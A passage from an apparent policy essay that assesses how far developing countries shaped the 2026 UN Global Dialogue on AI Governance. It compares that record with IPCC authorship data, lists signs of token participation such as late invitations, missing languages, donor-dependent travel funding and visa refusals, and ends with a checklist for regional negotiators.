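Nobody outside the process can tell whether any submission changed the co-chairs' wording, because no public record appears to match requests with passages. Private conversations between delegates leave no record. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants at a meeting in Geneva the next day concluded that UN processes on AI had not been open enough about how contributions shape outcomes. The UN's published ranking is by type of organisation, not region, so it is also unclear whether Asian and African contributors put safety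 first.

The evidence on the last two indicators is mixed. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, co-wrote the summary, and Costa Rica had co-led the talks on the resolution that created the Dialogue, so two small Latin American states held positions with real power over the text. On funding, the UN cites more than 350 commitments and initiatives on its Partnerships Hub, but these are announcements. In February, Guterres had named a target of $3 billion for the proposed Global Fund for AI, but the fund did not yet exist when the meeting ended.

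The Dialogue therefore shows wide participation and some influence by developing-country governments, mostly on a subject already on the agenda. There is little sign that southern civil society's main proposals had any effect. The 2027 session in New York will be a better test. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed that countries develop compatible incident reporting and methods for evaluating AI in many languages before that session. If those words appear in the common understandings that governments agree there, a reviewer can trace them to a dated speech.

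### Authors on the climate panel

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has a longer record. Experts from developing countries and economies in transition, a group that includes some formerly communist European states, made up 37 per cent of those selected for its fifth assessment, 44 per cent for the sixth and 51 per cent for the seventh, which is now under way.

Global-majority participation in climate assessments started low. In *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (2011), Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar found that 45 per cent of countries had never had an IPCC author. Europeans and North Americans made up more than three-quarters of all authors.

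Senior posts have been shared more evenly than authorship for some time. The panel's chair came from India from 2002 to 2015 and then from South Korea until 2023, and each working group normally has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. But nationality doesn't show where people trained or whom they publish with. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, by Esteve Corbera and colleagues (2016), examined the careers of the people who wrote the 2014 report on cutting emissions. American and British institutions dominated their training, and a small number of the writers regularly published together.

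IPCC authors also depend on published research, which someone must first have paid for. In 2021, Ayesha Tandon of Carbon Brief, a climate news site, looked at the 100 most-cited climate papers of the previous five years. About 90 per cent of their authors worked in Europe, North America or Australia, and fewer than 1 per cent in Africa. The IPCC did not necessarily use these papers, but its authors draw on the same unequal literature. One cause is funding. *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa*, by Indra Overland and colleagues (2022), found that from 1990 to 2020 institutions in Europe and the United States received 78 per cent of the money for research on Africa's climate, and African institutions less than 15 per cent.

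Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman (2024) examined 556 scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*. The scenarios projected that large gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor regions would persist to 2050. Modelling teams, mostly in rich countries, had produced the scenarios before the IPCC's authors began their assessment, so adding authors at that stage could not have changed the underlying assumptions. An AI panel with perfect regional balance would have the same problem if nearly all the evaluations it reviewed came from American, British and Chinese laboratories.

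The Dialogue should copy the IPCC's practice of publishing reviewers' comments on its drafts, along with the authors' responses. The 2021 report on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments. A reviewer in Dhaka can look up what happened to a particular objection and, if it was rejected, see the reason.

### Signs of token participation

Participation is token when organisers include people for appearances and give them no real chance to affect the result. Signs of this are usually visible before the talks begin.

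Late notice is the easiest to check. ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) shows that heads of state and government had their invitations by 23 April, at least 74 days before the Dialogue. The United Nations (2026) dated its letter to other organisations 20 May, 47 days before the Dialogue. Switzerland normally decides on a short-stay visa within 15 days but can take 45, so a slow decision would have left an applicant two days to prepare the application. When the United Nations opened the speakers' lists in June, it had not yet sent out the annotated programme and background notes. The five coalitions later asked for at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, which suggests that some speakers had received less.

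Language excludes people less visibly. The Dialogue provided interpretation in six languages, which is better than at most AI meetings, but not in Portuguese or Swahili. López said afterwards that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. In treaty talks, a more serious sign of exclusion is when delegates start bargaining over an English draft before the translations arrive.

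Travel money often depends on a few donors. The UN publishes the Dialogue's contributors, which is good practice, and lists four: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. One of them, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, paid for flights and up to three nights in Geneva for civil society experts, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. Even where funding is more routine, it can be limited. One United Nations negotiating committee pays for no more than two delegates per developing country. Two people can cover two parallel sessions, but that leaves no one free to rest, consult the capital or talk informally with other delegates.

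Visa refusals can keep invited people from attending. In 2024 Europe's Schengen countries, including Switzerland, refused about 46 per cent of short-stay applications from Nigeria, compared with about 15 per cent worldwide. Those figures include tourists, and people with a UN invitation probably do better. The next Dialogue is in New York, and the United States restricted entry from 19 countries, many of them African, in June 2025 and added more later. It exempted government delegates to the UN, but a researcher or campaigner from one of those countries may be unable to attend. Organisers should record who accepted an invitation and then could not come, because an attendance list leaves those people out.

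A continent can also seem well represented because the same few people keep appearing. If five people fill 20 African speaking places over a year, the organisers have heard from only five people, however good they are. It also matters who employs and funds these speakers, particularly if a company with an interest in the text pays them. Identical paragraphs in several countries' submissions are a reason to ask who wrote them, though governments in a bloc often share wording openly.

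The last sign is generous praise for inclusion when the text has not changed. In a press release on the first day of the Dialogue, the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, promised developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". But the UN says the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, so the main outcome was a summary that two ambassadors wrote. The UN's own definition of inclusion is stricter, requiring that people see their contributions reflected in outcomes.

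AI summits have had similar trouble. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, civil society groups had official sessions, but organisers did not admit them on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but exclude it from setting the agenda.

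### What organisers say in reply

Organisers face constraints. Tammsaar pointed out that the General Assembly had limited the Dialogue to two days, and López said it was not easy to organise something for the first time. They held regional and online consultations for people who could not travel. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the central tension is that the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes it harder to agree on anything specific.

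Cost is a weaker excuse than it seems. At $4,000 a trip, sending two delegates from each of 50 poor countries would cost $400,000. Host cities can also help. CAGI (2026), Geneva's welcome centre for international visitors, has supported 75,589 hotel nights for 10,932 delegates to the city's meetings. Replying to submissions would take fewer resources still. At ten minutes each, an official could record what happened to all 1,532 in about 255 hours, or 32 working days, and the co-chairs had nine weeks between the meeting and the summary.

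Speed is a better reason to limit participation when the danger is urgent, because a full round of translation and consultation can take months. It may justify fewer meetings, shorter statements or a small drafting group. It hardly justifies keeping the starting text secret or rejecting proposals without giving reasons, since neither saves much time. Setting explicit targets for balance also takes little time, and without them organisers can call almost any mix of people balanced. Before the Dialogue, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested such targets.

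### A checklist

The time limits below are suggestions for a meeting that negotiates text.

Before the talks:

- Did every delegation receive its invitation, the agenda and the starting text at least 90 days ahead, in a language it works in?
- Did at least two people from each poorer country have funding and visas 30 days ahead?
- Has the region dated its requests and kept a copy of the starting text?

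During the talks:

- How many different people from the region spoke, and in which sessions?
- Did anyone answer the region's proposals, and did the chair record the reasons for rejecting them?
- Have advisers disclosed who pays them?

After the talks:

- Which of the region's requests survived that were neither in the starting text nor demanded by a major power?
- Which clauses did the region manage to remove or weaken?
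- Does anyone from the region hold a post with power over the next draft?
- Has any promised money arrived, and who decides how to spend it?
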